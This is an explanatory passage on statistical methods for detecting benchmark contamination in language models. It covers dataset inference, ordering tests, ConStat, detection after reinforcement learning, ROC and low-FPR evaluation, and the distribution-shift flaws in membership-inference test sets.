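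LLM Dataset Inference, the method of Maini and colleagues, starts with a suspect set and a set of unseen texts from the same source. Their example is an author who suspects that a model has trained on a published book and who still has unpublished drafts. The method then works as follows:

1. Split each set into two parts, A and B.
2. Compute 52 scores for every text in part A. These include the loss, the zlib ratio, Min-K% and comparisons with other models.
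3. Fit a linear regression that predicts 0 for suspect texts and 1 for unseen ones. This gives the most weight to whichever scores work for this kind of text.
4. Apply the same weights to part B, and use a one-sided t-test to check whether the suspect texts have a lower average than the unseen ones.

The separate parts are necessary because a regression with 52 inputs would find some difference by luck in part A, even between two random samples of the same texts. Maini and colleagues repeat the procedure with ten random splits and combine the p-values as

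$$p_{\text{combined}} = 1-\prod_{i=1}^{10}(1-p_i)$$

The rule is demanding, since ten p-values of 0.01 combine to 0.096, only just below the cut-off of 0.1. In tests on Pythia models and the Pile, the public collection of texts on which those models were trained, the method detected the training data in all 20 parts of the Pile and raised no false alarms when unseen texts were compared with other unseen texts.

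Pooling amplifies any difference between the two sets, whatever its cause. If the suspect texts are slightly simpler than the unseen ones, by the same 0.1 standard deviations, the p-value will be just as low. Zhao, Maini and colleagues (2025) showed in *Unlocking Post-hoc Dataset Inference with Synthetic Data* that even a small difference can cause a false positive. They shuffled one blogger's posts, fine-tuned a Pythia model on some of them, and ran the test on posts the model had never seen, using other unseen posts for comparison. The p-value was 0.002 or lower every time, so the test wrongly indicated that the model had trained on the suspect posts.

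Zhao and colleagues attribute this to the topics and vocabulary of individual posts. They took between 5 and 25 passages from each post, and the two sets generally differed more when they took more. This looks partly like the clustering problem described earlier for repeated replies, since passages from one post are not independent. A benchmark with several questions about each reading passage could have the same problem.

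Zhao and colleagues developed Post-Hoc Dataset Inference, which generates comparison text for testers who have no suitable unseen text. The method cuts the suspect documents into passages of up to 64 tokens, shuffles them, and trains a text generator on some of them. It splits each remaining passage into a beginning and an ending, and the generator writes a new ending for each beginning. The real endings form the suspect set, and the generated endings form the comparison set.

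Synthetic text is still slightly different from real text, so the method needs a blind baseline, a classifier that sees only the texts and never the model under test. This classifier, $c_{\text{text}}$, estimates the probability that an ending is synthetic. A second classifier, $c_{\text{comb}}$, sees the text and also the tested model's scores for it, such as the loss. For a real ending $x$ and its synthetic counterpart $x'$, the method calculates

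$$\big[c_{\text{comb}}(x')-c_{\text{comb}}(x)\big]-\big[c_{\text{text}}(x')-c_{\text{text}}(x)\big]$$

If the average is reliably above zero, the model's scores help separate real from synthetic endings beyond what the text alone allows, and the method classifies the real endings as training data. On blog posts the model had trained on, adding its scores raised the AUC from 53.8% to 55.6% (p = 0.01). On unseen posts, the AUC rose only from 53.8% to 53.9% (p = 0.13).

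The method depends heavily on the generator. When Zhao and colleagues asked GPT-4 to paraphrase the texts instead, a text-only classifier could recognise the paraphrases almost perfectly, partly because GPT-4 overused words such as "remarkable" and "moreover". The difference was so large that the model's scores added no information, and the method missed real training data. *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing* (Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert, 2026) reports a similar failure when the generator had only 2,000 documents per dataset, which is closer to the size of a benchmark.

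The detector can also produce false positives. Generated text tends to be simpler and easier to predict, so a language model's loss can reveal that a text is synthetic. The combined classifier could then beat the text-only one even if the language model was never trained on the real endings. Zhao and colleagues reduce this risk by forcing the weights on the model's scores to be positive, so that a low loss on synthetic text cannot count as evidence of training on the real text.

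### Comparing a benchmark with itself

Two other methods avoid the need for unseen text by changing how they present the benchmark to the model.

CoDeC, short for Contamination Detection via Context, comes from Zawalski, Boubdir and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Data Contamination in LLMs via In-Context Learning*. It measures the model's average log probability for a benchmark item, then measures it again with another item from the same benchmark placed in front. With an unfamiliar benchmark, the extra item usually helps, because it shows the model the format and style. If the model has already trained on the benchmark, the extra item teaches it little and may disrupt what it has memorised. The score is the share of items for which the extra item lowers the model's confidence:

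$$S=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbb{1}\big[\text{LL}(x_i\mid \text{another item})-\text{LL}(x_i)<0\big]$$

This percentage does not measure the share of the benchmark that the model has seen. An untrained model, which has seen none of it, scores about 50% because the extra item changes its confidence at random. Zawalski and colleagues treat a score above 80% as a warning sign. They found that most unseen datasets score below 20%, but some reach 60%, partly because the items in some datasets are too varied for one to help the model predict another. They therefore recommend running several models on the same benchmark and looking for outliers.

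They report that 100 items are enough for a stable score. But the Wilson interval for 80 items out of 100 is 71% to 87%, so a score near the threshold on a small benchmark is weak evidence either way.

CoDeC cannot show which split of a benchmark a model was trained on. When Zawalski and colleagues fine-tuned a Pythia model on part of MMLU, its CoDeC score was also high on MMLU questions it had not seen. Training on closely related data, such as synthetic imitations of a benchmark, can have a similar effect. They consider this useful because a model that has learned a benchmark's patterns may do well on it without having learned much else. But a model properly trained on only the training split could get the same score as one trained on the test questions.

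*Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models* (Oren, Meister and colleagues, 2023) tests for a more specific trace of contamination, the order of a benchmark's questions. Public benchmarks are files with their questions in a fixed order, and a model trained on such a file may have learned that order. If the order is arbitrary, a model that has never seen the file should not systematically assign the original order a higher probability than shuffled versions.

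In the simple form of the test, the tester joins all the questions into one long text, measures its log probability, and does the same for $m$ shuffled copies. If $h$ of the copies are more probable than the original, the p-value is

$$\hat p = \frac{h+1}{m+1}$$

As with decoys for a trigger, the number of shuffles limits how low the p-value can go, and very low values would require an enormous number. Oren and colleagues therefore prefer a version that cuts the benchmark into consecutive blocks, about 50 in their experiments. For each block it calculates

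$$s_i = \log p(\text{original order}) - \text{average of } \log p(\text{shuffled orders})$$

and a one-sided t-test checks whether the average of these differences is above zero.

They trained a 1.4-billion-parameter model on ordinary text plus ten test sets, most of them cut to about 1,000 examples. The block version gave p-values close to zero for sets that appeared at least ten times in the training data and sometimes detected sets that appeared only twice. It found little evidence of contamination in four public models.

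This is better evidence for a split-level claim than the other methods provide, because a clean model would assign the file's exact order an unusually high probability only by luck. The false positive guarantee fails if the order is not arbitrary. If a file groups its chemistry questions together, for example, neighbouring questions help to predict each other, and a clean model may assign the original order a higher probability than a shuffled one. The test also misses contamination that leaves no trace of the order, such as individual questions copied onto different web pages, so a negative result is much weaker evidence than a positive one.

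### Measuring inflation directly

ConStat tests whether the benchmark score is too high, whatever the cause. The tester runs the suspect model and a group of reference models on the benchmark $D$ and on a second, similar benchmark $D_{\text{ref}}$. The two may differ in difficulty, so ConStat uses the reference models to fit a curve $H$ that converts a score on the second benchmark into the expected score on the first. The estimated inflation is

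$$\delta = S_D(M)-H\big(S_{D_{\text{ref}}}(M)\big)$$

where $S_D(M)$ is the model's actual score on $D$. In an illustration by Dekoninck and colleagues, a model scores 60% on the second benchmark, which corresponds to 37% on the original. Its actual score there is 72%, so the inflation is 35 points. ConStat finds a confidence interval by repeating the calculation many times with randomly resampled questions and reference models.

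The choice of second benchmark determines what a positive result means. If the model does worse on reworded versions of the same questions, it has probably memorised the wording. If it does worse on new questions of the same kind, it may have memorised these particular problems. A different benchmark for the same skill gives the weakest evidence, because the two benchmarks may differ in other ways.

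Dekoninck and colleagues tested ConStat on 61 models that they had deliberately contaminated by fine-tuning on half of each benchmark. They used the other half to measure how much the contamination had inflated scores. When it compared results on the benchmark with results on new questions of the same kind, ConStat flagged 98% of the models, and its estimates of the inflation closely matched the measured values.

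The method can still mistake other advantages for contamination. With MathQA as the second benchmark, it estimated that the score of Microsoft's Phi-2 on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, was inflated by 36 points. Dekoninck and colleagues suspect that the answer format caused this, because the model could write out its reasoning on GSM8K but had to answer MathQA's multiple-choice questions immediately. If the reference models are contaminated, the expected score rises and ConStat measures only the excess over their level. If a language model writes the new questions, they will probably be unusually easy for that model, which could hide inflation in its own score.

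### What each method needs

| Method | Access to the model | Comparison needed | Claim it can support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss, zlib, Min-K%, Min-K%++, ReCaLL | Token probabilities | Similar unseen texts | Text-level |
| LLM Dataset Inference | Token probabilities | Unseen texts from the same source | Split-level |
| Post-Hoc Dataset Inference | Token probabilities | Synthetic texts, and enough real text to train a generator | Split-level |
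| CoDeC | Token probabilities | Other models on the same benchmark | Exposure to the benchmark or similar data |
| Ordering test | Token probabilities for long texts | Shuffled copies of the benchmark | Split-level |
| ConStat | Answers only | A second benchmark and a group of other models | Score inflation |

ConStat is the only method in the table that works without token probabilities, but researchers have also developed versions of dataset inference that do. *Hey, That's My Data! Token-Only Dataset Inference in Large Language Models* (2025) fine-tunes the model on part of the suspect data and measures how much its output changes on the rest. The changes were larger for data from the original training set. The tester needs an interface that allows fine-tuning, which is often a separate service. *Blackbox Dataset Inference for LLM* (2025) presents another method for text-only access, but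 excludes models trained on fewer than half of the suspect samples. This exclusion matters for benchmarks because sometimes only a few questions leak.

### Detection after reinforcement learning

All methods based on token probabilities assume that training made the benchmark's text more predictable. Pretraining and supervised fine-tuning do this directly, because they adjust the weights to make the training text more likely. In reinforcement learning for maths and coding, the model instead writes its own answers to a question, a program marks them, and training makes the successful kinds of answer more likely. The model may therefore practise a benchmark question many times without learning to reproduce the published question or solution.

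Tao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Data Contamination from Reinforcement Learning Post-training for Large Language Models*, measured how much this weakens detection. They added half the problems from the 2024 and 2025 editions of AIME, an American maths contest, to the reinforcement-learning data of two models. They did similar experiments with two sets of synthetic logic puzzles, which the models could not have seen in pretraining. They also adapted the older detectors to score the model's responses instead of the questions. The table gives the average AUC over the four datasets:

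| Detector | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | DeepSeek-Math-7B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 51% | 53% |
| Min-K% | 49% | 42% |
| Min-K%++ | 44% | 51% |
| ReCaLL | 59% | 54% |
| Self-Critique | 70% | 64% |

Self-Critique is their own method. It relies on the tendency of reinforcement learning to narrow a model's answers to one rewarded line of reasoning. The tester asks for a solution, shows it to the model, and asks for a different one. At each token of both answers, the tester records the entropy, or uncertainty, of the model's predictions. This gives two sequences, $E_1$ and $E_2$. The score is

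$$\cos(E_1,E_2)\times\frac{\min(|E_1|,|E_2|)}{\max(|E_1|,|E_2|)}$$

where $\cos$ is the cosine similarity after padding the shorter sequence with zeros, and $|E|$ is a sequence's length. A high score means that the model's uncertainty followed much the same pattern both times, as if it could not leave its original path. The method does not need the full set of predictions. On AIME 2025, using only the three most likely tokens at each step gave an AUC of 70%, compared with 72% for the top 50.

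A problem with only one natural solution could produce the same score even if the model never trained on it. The AIME results are also uncertain because each edition has only 30 problems. The test compares 15 members with 15 non-members, so a 95% interval around an AUC of 72% runs from roughly 54% to 90%. The method seems to detect something that the older scores miss, but it is much too weak to establish whether a particular question was in the training data.

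Reinforcement learning can also hide contamination from an earlier stage. Wang, Li and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on data that included benchmark questions with worked answers. Its average score was 47.2%, compared with 38.4% after fine-tuning on clean data, and a detector based on loss had an AUC of about 75%. After further reinforcement learning on clean data, the detector's AUC fell to 61%. The contaminated model still scored 45.6%, 5 points more than a model trained on clean data at both stages, so it kept most of its advantage.

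The result was starker for models that were already good at reasoning. Fine-tuning an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model on benchmark questions and reasoning raised its average score from 48% to 60%, but most detectors did little better than guessing. The contaminated models had also become more confident on similar questions they had not seen, so seen and unseen questions looked alike. A low score from a probability-based detector is therefore poor evidence that a reasoning model is uncontaminated.

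One response is to compare the model's internal representations layer by layer, as Gwak, Kwak and colleagues (2026) do in *LaRA*. They report better detection after reinforcement learning than with methods that use only outputs. Their method requires the weights, so it is no longer a pure runtime probe. ConStat might be more robust than the other runtime probes because it uses only the model's answers, but neither Tao and colleagues nor Wang, Li and colleagues included it in their comparisons. It would also miss some leaks by design. If practising on benchmark questions made a model equally good at new questions of the same kind, ConStat would count the improvement as real ability.

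## How do ROC curves and true positive rates at a fixed false positive rate grade a detector?

The last section gave an AUC for most detectors, such as the 70% that Self-Critique averaged on one model. An AUC summarises how well a detector's scores separate members from non-members, but two detectors with the same AUC can differ greatly in how far to trust them when they flag a particular text.

Testers grade a detector with the guessing game described earlier. The detector scores each text, and the tester flags texts that score above a threshold. If a low score points to membership, as with the loss, the tester reverses the sign first. In practice, testers skip the coin flips, score a fixed set of each kind of text, and calculate the two error rates directly.

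### A ROC curve by hand

Suppose a detector gives five members the scores 9.1, 8.0, 6.7, 5.2 and 3.0, and five non-members 7.4, 4.8, 4.1, 2.5 and 1.6. As the threshold falls, the detector flags one more text at a time:

| Threshold just below | Newly flagged text | TPR | FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.1 | Member | 20% | 0% |
| 8.0 | Member | 40% | 0% |
| 7.4 | Non-member | 40% | 20% |
| 6.7 | Member | 60% | 20% |
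| 5.2 | Member | 80% | 20% |
| 4.8 | Non-member | 80% | 40% |
| 4.1 | Non-member | 80% | 60% |
| 3.0 | Member | 100% | 60% |
| 2.5 | Non-member | 100% | 80% |
| 1.6 | Non-member | 100% | 100% |

The ROC curve plots the TPR on the vertical axis against the FPR on the horizontal axis. It starts at the bottom left and moves up for every member and right for every non-member. If a detector guesses at random, its curve stays close to the diagonal.

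Each step to the right adds a strip 20% wide to the area under the curve. The strips have heights of 40%, 80%, 80%, 100% and 100%, so the AUC is 80%. The height of a strip is also the share of members that outscore that non-member, which gives the AUC a simpler meaning:

$$\text{AUC} = P(s_{\text{member}} > s_{\text{non-member}}) + \tfrac{1}{2}P(s_{\text{member}} = s_{\text{non-member}})$$

Here the member has the higher score in 20 of the 25 possible pairs, which is again 80%.

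### Two detectors with the same AUC

If the scores of members and non-members both follow normal distributions, the AUC has a formula, which Jälkö, Pradhan and colleagues (2026), in *On Reliability of Membership Inference Vulnerability Evaluation*, take from earlier work:

$$\text{AUC} = \Phi\big((\mu_1-\mu_0)\,/\,\sqrt{\sigma_1^2+\sigma_0^2}\,\big)$$

Here $\mu_1$ and $\sigma_1$ are the mean and standard deviation of the members' scores, $\mu_0$ and $\sigma_0$ are those of the non-members' scores, and $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The formula makes it easy to construct two detectors with the same AUC. For both, let non-members have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Detector A gives members a mean of 1.17 and a standard deviation of 2, while detector B gives them a mean of 0.59 and a standard deviation of 0.5. Both have an AUC of 70%, but their curves are very different:

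| FPR | TPR of detector A | TPR of detector B |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 28% | 0.03% |
| 10% | 48% | 8% |
| 50% | 72% | 88% |

Detector A gives some members scores that non-members almost never reach, while Detector B raises nearly every member's score slightly, so none of them stands out. At a 1% FPR, A catches 28% of members and B catches about 0.03%, which is less than the 1% that random guessing would catch.

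Real detectors can differ in the same way, though less dramatically. In *Fast-MIA*, Takahashi and Ishihara (2026) ran several on an older model, LLaMA 30B. The zlib score had an AUC of 69.8% and a TPR of 14.5% at a 5% FPR. Min-K%, with K set to 20, had a slightly lower AUC of 69.3% but caught about one and a half times as many members at the same FPR, with a TPR of 22.0%.

### Why an accusation needs a low false positive rate

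*Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (Carlini, Chien and colleagues, 2021) makes the usual case for judging detectors at a low FPR. Privacy researchers call these detectors membership inference attacks, because an attacker could use one to learn whether somebody's data was in a training set. The paper tests a simple loss-based detector on an image classifier and finds that it was right about 60% of the time. But for the 1% of images with the lowest loss, which the detector ranked as most likely to be members, it was right only 48% of the time. For the 1% with the highest loss, it was always right that they were non-members. The detector could confidently identify some non-members but no members, and a single accuracy figure doesn't show that difference.

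An AUC has much the same weakness. More than half of this detector's AUC came from FPRs above 50%, where a detector flags most of the clean examples. Carlini and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the TPR at a fixed low FPR, such as 0.1%, along with the full ROC curve on logarithmic axes. On ordinary axes, FPRs below 1% take up only the first hundredth of the horizontal axis.

They were concerned about privacy, where confidently identifying even a few people does harm. The concern with benchmarks is false accusation. A detector with a 10% FPR would flag about 100 questions in a clean benchmark of 1,000, so a developer could reasonably dismiss an accusation based on one flagged question. Gwak and colleagues report the TPR at a 5% FPR because wrongly labelling clean texts is harmful, but even that rate would falsely flag about 50 of the 1,000 questions.

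*Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained* (Zhang, Das and colleagues, 2024) argues that even a low measured FPR may not be the rate an accuser needs. The accuser needs to know how often a test would flag a particular text if the model had been trained without it. Testers instead measure how often the test flags other unseen texts on a single model. In the paper's example, a model trained without the text has an even chance of giving it a loss of 0, and every other unseen text always gets a loss of 1. The measured FPR is zero, but a test based on low loss would wrongly accuse a model trained without the text half the time. Estimating the right rate directly would mean retraining the model many times without the text, which is too expensive for a large commercial model.

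Zhang and colleagues instead suggest that a benchmark's author pick a random string from $N$ possibilities and put it in the file before publishing. A model that wasn't trained on the file has at most a $k/N$ chance of ranking that string among its $k$ most likely of the $N$, by the same reasoning as for decoy triggers. This method doesn't work for benchmarks already published without such a string.

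### How few texts set the threshold

A low FPR is hard to measure because very few texts determine it. The ten highest scores set the 1% threshold when there are 1,000 non-members, and a single score sets it when there are 100. *Evaluating Differential Privacy Against Membership Inference in Federated Learning* (2026) had 103 non-members in one test, so the FPR could change only in steps of 0.97 percentage points.

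The threshold that lets through exactly 1% of the test texts may let through more or less of all similar texts. The table shows the range that would contain its true FPR 95% of the time, assuming independent texts:

| Non-members | Target FPR | False positives allowed | Likely range of the true FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1% | 1 | 0.03% to 3.6% |
| 1,000 | 1% | 10 | 0.5% to 1.7% |
| 10,000 | 1% | 100 | 0.8% to 1.2% |
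| 1,000 | 0.1% | 1 | 0.003% to 0.4% |
| 10,000 | 0.1% | 10 | 0.05% to 0.17% |

This uncertainty alone could put detector A's TPR between 12% and 38% with 100 non-members, and between 24% and 32% with 1,000. Estimating a 0.1% FPR takes ten times as many non-members as estimating a 1% FPR with similar relative precision.

Rounding also matters when so few errors are allowed. *ImpMIA* (2025) tested a detector at a 0.01% FPR, which rounds down to two false positives among 25,000 non-members and five among 55,000. The detector's TPR was higher with the larger set, even though the extra non-members gave it more chances to produce false positives.

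A bootstrap turns this uncertainty into an interval for the TPR:

1. Draw 1,000 members at random from the 1,000 in the test, with replacement, so that some appear twice and others not at all.
2. Do the same for the non-members.
3. Find the 1% threshold again from the new non-members, and calculate the TPR on the new members.
4. Repeat this 1,000 times or more, and take the range that holds the middle 95% of the results.

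Resampling both groups is important. If the tester keeps the original threshold and resamples only the members, detector A's interval is about 25% to 31%. Resampling the non-members as well widens it to about 23% to 33%.

The bootstrap can't correct for having too few non-members. If one score sets the threshold, no resample can contain a score higher than the highest observed. The bootstrap also treats the texts as independent, so a tester with several questions about each reading passage should resample whole passages. Finally, a bootstrap on one trained model doesn't measure how results vary when the model is retrained. Jebreel and Sánchez (2026), in *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions*, retrained classifiers with different random seeds and found that the set of examples flagged at a very low FPR changed substantially between runs. Their models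 were not language models, but a bootstrap on one language model would also fail to detect any such instability.

A useless detector can appear to work by chance. With 1,000 texts of each kind and a 1% FPR, it flags 10 members on average, but it could easily flag anywhere from 3 to 20. *A hierarchical approach for assessing the vulnerability of tree-based classification models* (2025) accounts for this by calculating how likely the result would be if the detector had picked its flagged records at random. By that test, a detector needs a TPR of about 2% to be significant at the usual 5% level. When Wang and colleagues tested six detectors on five sizes of Pythia model, the TPRs at a 1% FPR ranged from 0.6% to 2.5%, although no AUC was significantly above 50%. Because there were 30 tests, a highest TPR of 2.5% is much less surprising than it would be in a single test.

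### Moving a threshold

To report a TPR at a 1% FPR, a tester usually uses the test labels to set the threshold at the score that exactly 1% of non-member texts exceed. Someone investigating a new benchmark doesn't have those labels and must get a threshold from another source.

Suppose a model gives non-members an average loss of 3.0, with a standard deviation of 0.3. Flagging every text with a loss below 2.3 gives an FPR of 1%. If a larger model predicts all text a little better and the average falls to 2.7, the same threshold flags 9% of non-members. Shorter texts can also raise the FPR, because an average over fewer tokens is noisier. Texts a quarter as long might have twice the standard deviation, and the original threshold would then flag 12% of non-members on the original model.

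In *A Statistical and Multi-Perspective Revisiting of the Membership Inference Attack*, Chen, Han and Miyao (2024) tested detectors on Pythia models and parts of the Pile, choosing for each test the threshold that best balanced the two error rates. That threshold changed with the domain and the size of the model, and sometimes between samples from the same domain. Detectors also tended to do better on longer texts. *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (2024) limits this effect by using only documents of more than 100 words and cutting them to at most 200.

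*Tag&Tab* (2025) also concludes that each combination of model and dataset needs its own threshold. Its detector did well on one dataset with a threshold of 0.0392, but the same threshold did poorly on mathematical text, where the AUC was below 60%. AUC doesn't depend on the threshold, so the score itself must have been weak on mathematics, and recalibrating would not have helped much. In the same paper, a classifier trained on the detector's scores for text from a technical chat forum had an AUC of 97% on that forum and below 50% on most other kinds of text.

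Researchers who study smaller models often set the threshold with shadow models, which they train to imitate the target and whose training data they know. *Practical Bayes-Optimal Membership Inference Attacks* (2025) reports that suitable thresholds varied little across ten target models. But Jebreel and Sánchez found that shadow thresholds produced FPRs that differed from the intended ones, and that the share of flags that were correct often fell well below the near-perfect level they got with thresholds set on the target itself. Few testers could afford to train shadow copies of a large language model anyway. It is more practical to set the threshold by running the released model on texts it can't have seen, matched to the benchmark in subject, format and length.

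### Picking the best result and averaging the rest

A tester who tries many detector settings and reports only the best result will overstate performance. Suppose that 20 settings are all useless and their results are independent. With 1,000 positive and 1,000 negative texts, the best setting will typically have a TPR of about 2% at a 1% FPR, twice the rate expected from guessing. The best setting can also depend on the metric. Of the six values of K that Takahashi and Ishihara tried for Min-K%, 30 gave the highest AUC and 20 gave the highest TPR at a 5% FPR.

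Chen and colleagues ran 4,860 experiments for each detector, varying the domain, text length, model size and random seed. Most AUCs were between 50% and 52%. ReCaLL's highest AUC, 81%, would look impressive alone, but ReCaLL exceeded 55% in only 127 experiments (2.6%). Min-K%++ exceeded 55% most often, in 8.4% of experiments. Some of the AUCs above 55% may have been luck, because the smallest tests had only 100 texts of each kind, and at that size a detector that guesses at random exceeds 55% about 11% of the time.

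The remedy is to make every choice before looking at the final test data. In *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?*, Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2026) divide their texts into three parts. They use the first to develop the score and the second to choose between detectors and estimate how well the chosen one will perform. They leave the third part untouched until the final test.

Averages over several domains can also mislead. A detector with an AUC of 60% on legal text and 40% on code averages 50%, which hides that it does better than chance on legal text and worse than chance on code. Pooling the texts into one test can make a detector seem to recognise members when it can't. Suppose a detector scores every piece of code above every legal text but can't recognise members within either group. If 80% of the members are code and 80% of the non-members are legal text, the pooled AUC is 80%.

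Pooling also hides unequal false positive rates. If the non-members in that example were half code and half legal text, a threshold set for a 1% overall false positive rate would flag 2% of the clean code and none of the clean legal text. Jälkö and colleagues show that a single threshold also gives each individual text a different false positive rate. They correct for this by comparing each text's score with its scores under models that were not trained on it, which again requires shadow models.

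*LeakBoost* (2026) reports the TPR at one fixed FPR along with a partial AUC, the area under only the low-FPR end of the curve. Averaging over that range makes the result less sensitive to a single score. A partial AUC still needs many non-members, and it does not help a tester choose a threshold.

### p-values for whole benchmarks

Methods that test a whole benchmark, such as LLM Dataset Inference, report a p-value instead of flagging individual texts. The cut-off for the p-value is a false positive rate for benchmarks. If a test's assumptions hold, a clean benchmark has a 10% chance of a p-value below 0.1. A tester who applies that cut-off to 20 clean benchmarks should expect to flag two, and has an 88% chance of flagging at least one if the results are independent. To keep the chance of any false flag below 10%, the tester would need a cut-off of 0.005 for each benchmark.

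Maini and colleagues used this cut-off and had no false alarms on the 20 parts of the Pile, which would happen only 12% of the time if the rule's false positive rate were 10%. But their strict formula for combining ten p-values probably makes the rate closer to 1% than 10%. The same cut-off is much looser when applied to a single t-test.

Zarzecki and colleagues also used a threshold of 0.1. LLM Dataset Inference flagged the training splits of MMLU and of DROP, a reading-comprehension benchmark, for all three sizes of OLMo 2 they tested, although the models had not trained on either. These were six false positives in 15 tests on unseen data, where one or two would be expected. Errors are probably correlated across the three sizes, but the result still suggests that the test's assumptions failed.

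According to a footnote, Post-Hoc Dataset Inference raised its p-value cut-off from 0.05 to 0.1, partly because the p-values for known training data were too high. Changing a cut-off after seeing the results is another way of choosing a threshold on the test data, and here it doubled the nominal false positive rate. The change did not affect the main results on the Pile, because no p-value there was between 0.05 and 0.1.

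A tester can check a test's actual false positive rate by running the test many times on data known to be clean. Shihab and colleagues did this for a test with a nominal rate of 5% and measured rates between 0.9% and 4.5%, so the test was somewhat conservative.

The counterpart of the TPR for a whole benchmark is power, the chance that the test detects contamination when a given share $\alpha$ of the questions has leaked. It depends on how far apart the average scores are, measured in standard deviations of the non-members' scores. Shihab and colleagues call this efficacy, $e$. For 80% power with a 5% false positive rate, the number of questions needed is roughly

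$$m \approx \left(\frac{2.486}{\alpha e}\right)^2$$

if the tester also has a much larger set of clean questions for comparison. With a fifth of the questions leaked, detector A would need about 112 questions and detector B about 450, despite their identical AUCs. Detector B is almost useless for accusing anyone over a single question, but pooling can still make it informative about a benchmark.

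The formula tends to overestimate the test's power when it gives a small number of questions. Shihab and colleagues tried it in nine experiments that passed their check for differences between the members and non-members. The power was between 1% and 74%, below the intended 80%. They suspect that the normal approximation is inaccurate for such small samples, and recommend simulating the actual test on scores from known members and non-members. In eight of the nine experiments, simulation gave a sample size with a power of 79% to 92%. In the ninth, it correctly showed that none of the sample sizes tried would be enough, whereas the formula had given 22 questions, with which the test had a power of 1%.

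## Why do contamination detectors fail on real benchmarks?

All of these ways of grading a detector assume that members and non-members differ only in whether the model trained on them. If the two groups also differ in some other way, called a distribution shift, a high AUC or a low p-value may reflect that difference rather than training. Many published results have this flaw, and a different form of it occurs when auditors test real benchmarks.

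### Test sets that give the answer away

For some time, WikiMIA was a standard test set for contamination detectors. Its members are Wikipedia pages about events from before 2017, and its non-members are pages from after the start of 2023. Any model that finished training between those dates could have seen the first group but not the second, so researchers could test detectors on models whose training data was secret.

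A detector based on loss can score well on WikiMIA by separating old pages from new ones, even if it can't detect whether a page was in the training data. A model trained in 2022 will have a high loss on a page about a 2023 event because the page is full of unfamiliar names. Its loss will be lower on a page about a 2015 event, even if that page was never in its training data.

Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024), in *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, measured how well members can be identified from the texts alone. Their simplest blind baseline labels a WikiMIA text a member if the latest date in it is before 2023. It identified 52.3% of members at a 5% false positive rate, compared with 43.2% for the best published detector, Min-K%++. A second baseline, trained on 80% of the texts to recognize words typical of members and non-members, identified 94.7% of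 the members in the remaining texts.

They found similar clues in seven other test sets. The table shows six of the eight:

| Test set | Difference between the groups | Measure | Best detector | Blind baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WikiMIA | Date of the event | TPR at 5% FPR | 43.2% | 94.7% |
| BookMIA | Date of publication | AUC | 88.0% | 91.4% |
| arXiv papers, all dates against one month | Dates of the works cited | TPR at 1% FPR | 5.9% | 10.6% |
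| arXiv papers, one month against the next | Fashionable topics | TPR at 1% FPR | 2.5% | 2.7% |
| Project Gutenberg books | Format of the preface | TPR at 1% FPR | 18.8% | 55.1% |
| LAION-MI image captions | Machine translation | TPR at 1% FPR | 2.5% | 8.9% |

The blind baseline won by less than a point on three of the eight sets, and for the arXiv and Gutenberg sets Das and colleagues had to collect similar texts themselves because the originals were not public. The comparison is also uneven, since the word-based baselines learned from labelled examples and Min-K%++ did not. But it doesn't have to be fair, because the purpose of a blind baseline is to check whether the test set can be solved without the model. Min-K%++ may get some of its 43.2% from the model, but results on WikiMIA can't show how much.

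In the Gutenberg set, a clue as small as the ending of a web link can help distinguish members from non-members. The set was built to match the books' original publication dates, but the non-members were added to Project Gutenberg later, after it had changed the preface it adds to each book. One of those changes was a link ending in ".html" instead of ".htm". Even without any formatting clues, a blind baseline caught 16.6% of members at a 1% FPR.

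LAION-MI shows that matching members and non-members on average isn't enough. Its non-members are captions machine-translated into English, filtered to keep only those that a classifier could not easily distinguish from members. A few members still contained Russian letters or unusual spaces that the translation program rarely or never produced. These rare characters hardly affect the AUC, but they greatly affect the true positive rate at a 1% FPR. A tester should therefore evaluate the blind baseline at the same FPR as the detector.

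### Removing duplicates from one side

Deduplication can create a difference between two groups that started out the same. Suppose that 30% of the documents in a corpus have one near-copy elsewhere in it, and a developer holds out 1% of the documents at random. At first, about 30% of each group has a near-copy. A researcher then deletes every held-out document that resembles a training document, to ensure that the non-members are unseen. This removes 99% of the held-out documents that have a near-copy, because 99% of those copies are in the training data. Fewer than 1% of the remaining non-members have a near-copy, compared with about 30% of the members (the training documents). Text that people often copy, such as licences and press releases, has its own vocabulary, so a blind classifier can use the difference to help tell members from non-members.

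*Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* filtered its test set, MIMIR, in roughly this way. Wang and colleagues cite a later finding that a blind classifier reached an AUC of up to 86% on some versions of MIMIR. They recommend deduplicating the whole corpus before splitting it at random, but this can't be done for a model that has already been trained.

Jónsson's (2026) bachelor's thesis, *Evaluating SURP MIA performance on code samples*, found the same problem in code. The members were 50,000 Java files that exactly matched files in the training data of two code models, and the non-members were 50,000 files with neither an exact nor a near match. The blind baseline had an AUC of 91%, while the detectors reached only 64% to 70%.

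Jónsson then tried to repair the test set by keeping only the files that the blind classifier scored as ambiguous. A newly trained blind classifier still had an AUC of about 66% on these files, slightly above the best detector's 63%. Jónsson takes this as a sign that the detectors would do no better than chance on properly matched files. That may be right, but the experiment can't show it because these files were still not properly matched.

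Researchers still report results without a blind baseline. *Neural Breadcrumbs* (Makhija, Arivazhagan and colleagues, 2026), for example, trained a classifier on features of a model's internal states, using more than 2,000 features for one Pythia model. The classifier averaged an AUC of 85% across WikiMIA, BookMIA and MIMIR. On MIMIR's Wikipedia texts, it reached 89% with the 1-billion-parameter Pythia, while detectors that use only outputs scored close to 50%. The result would matter to anyone who has a model's weights, though the method is not a pure runtime probe.

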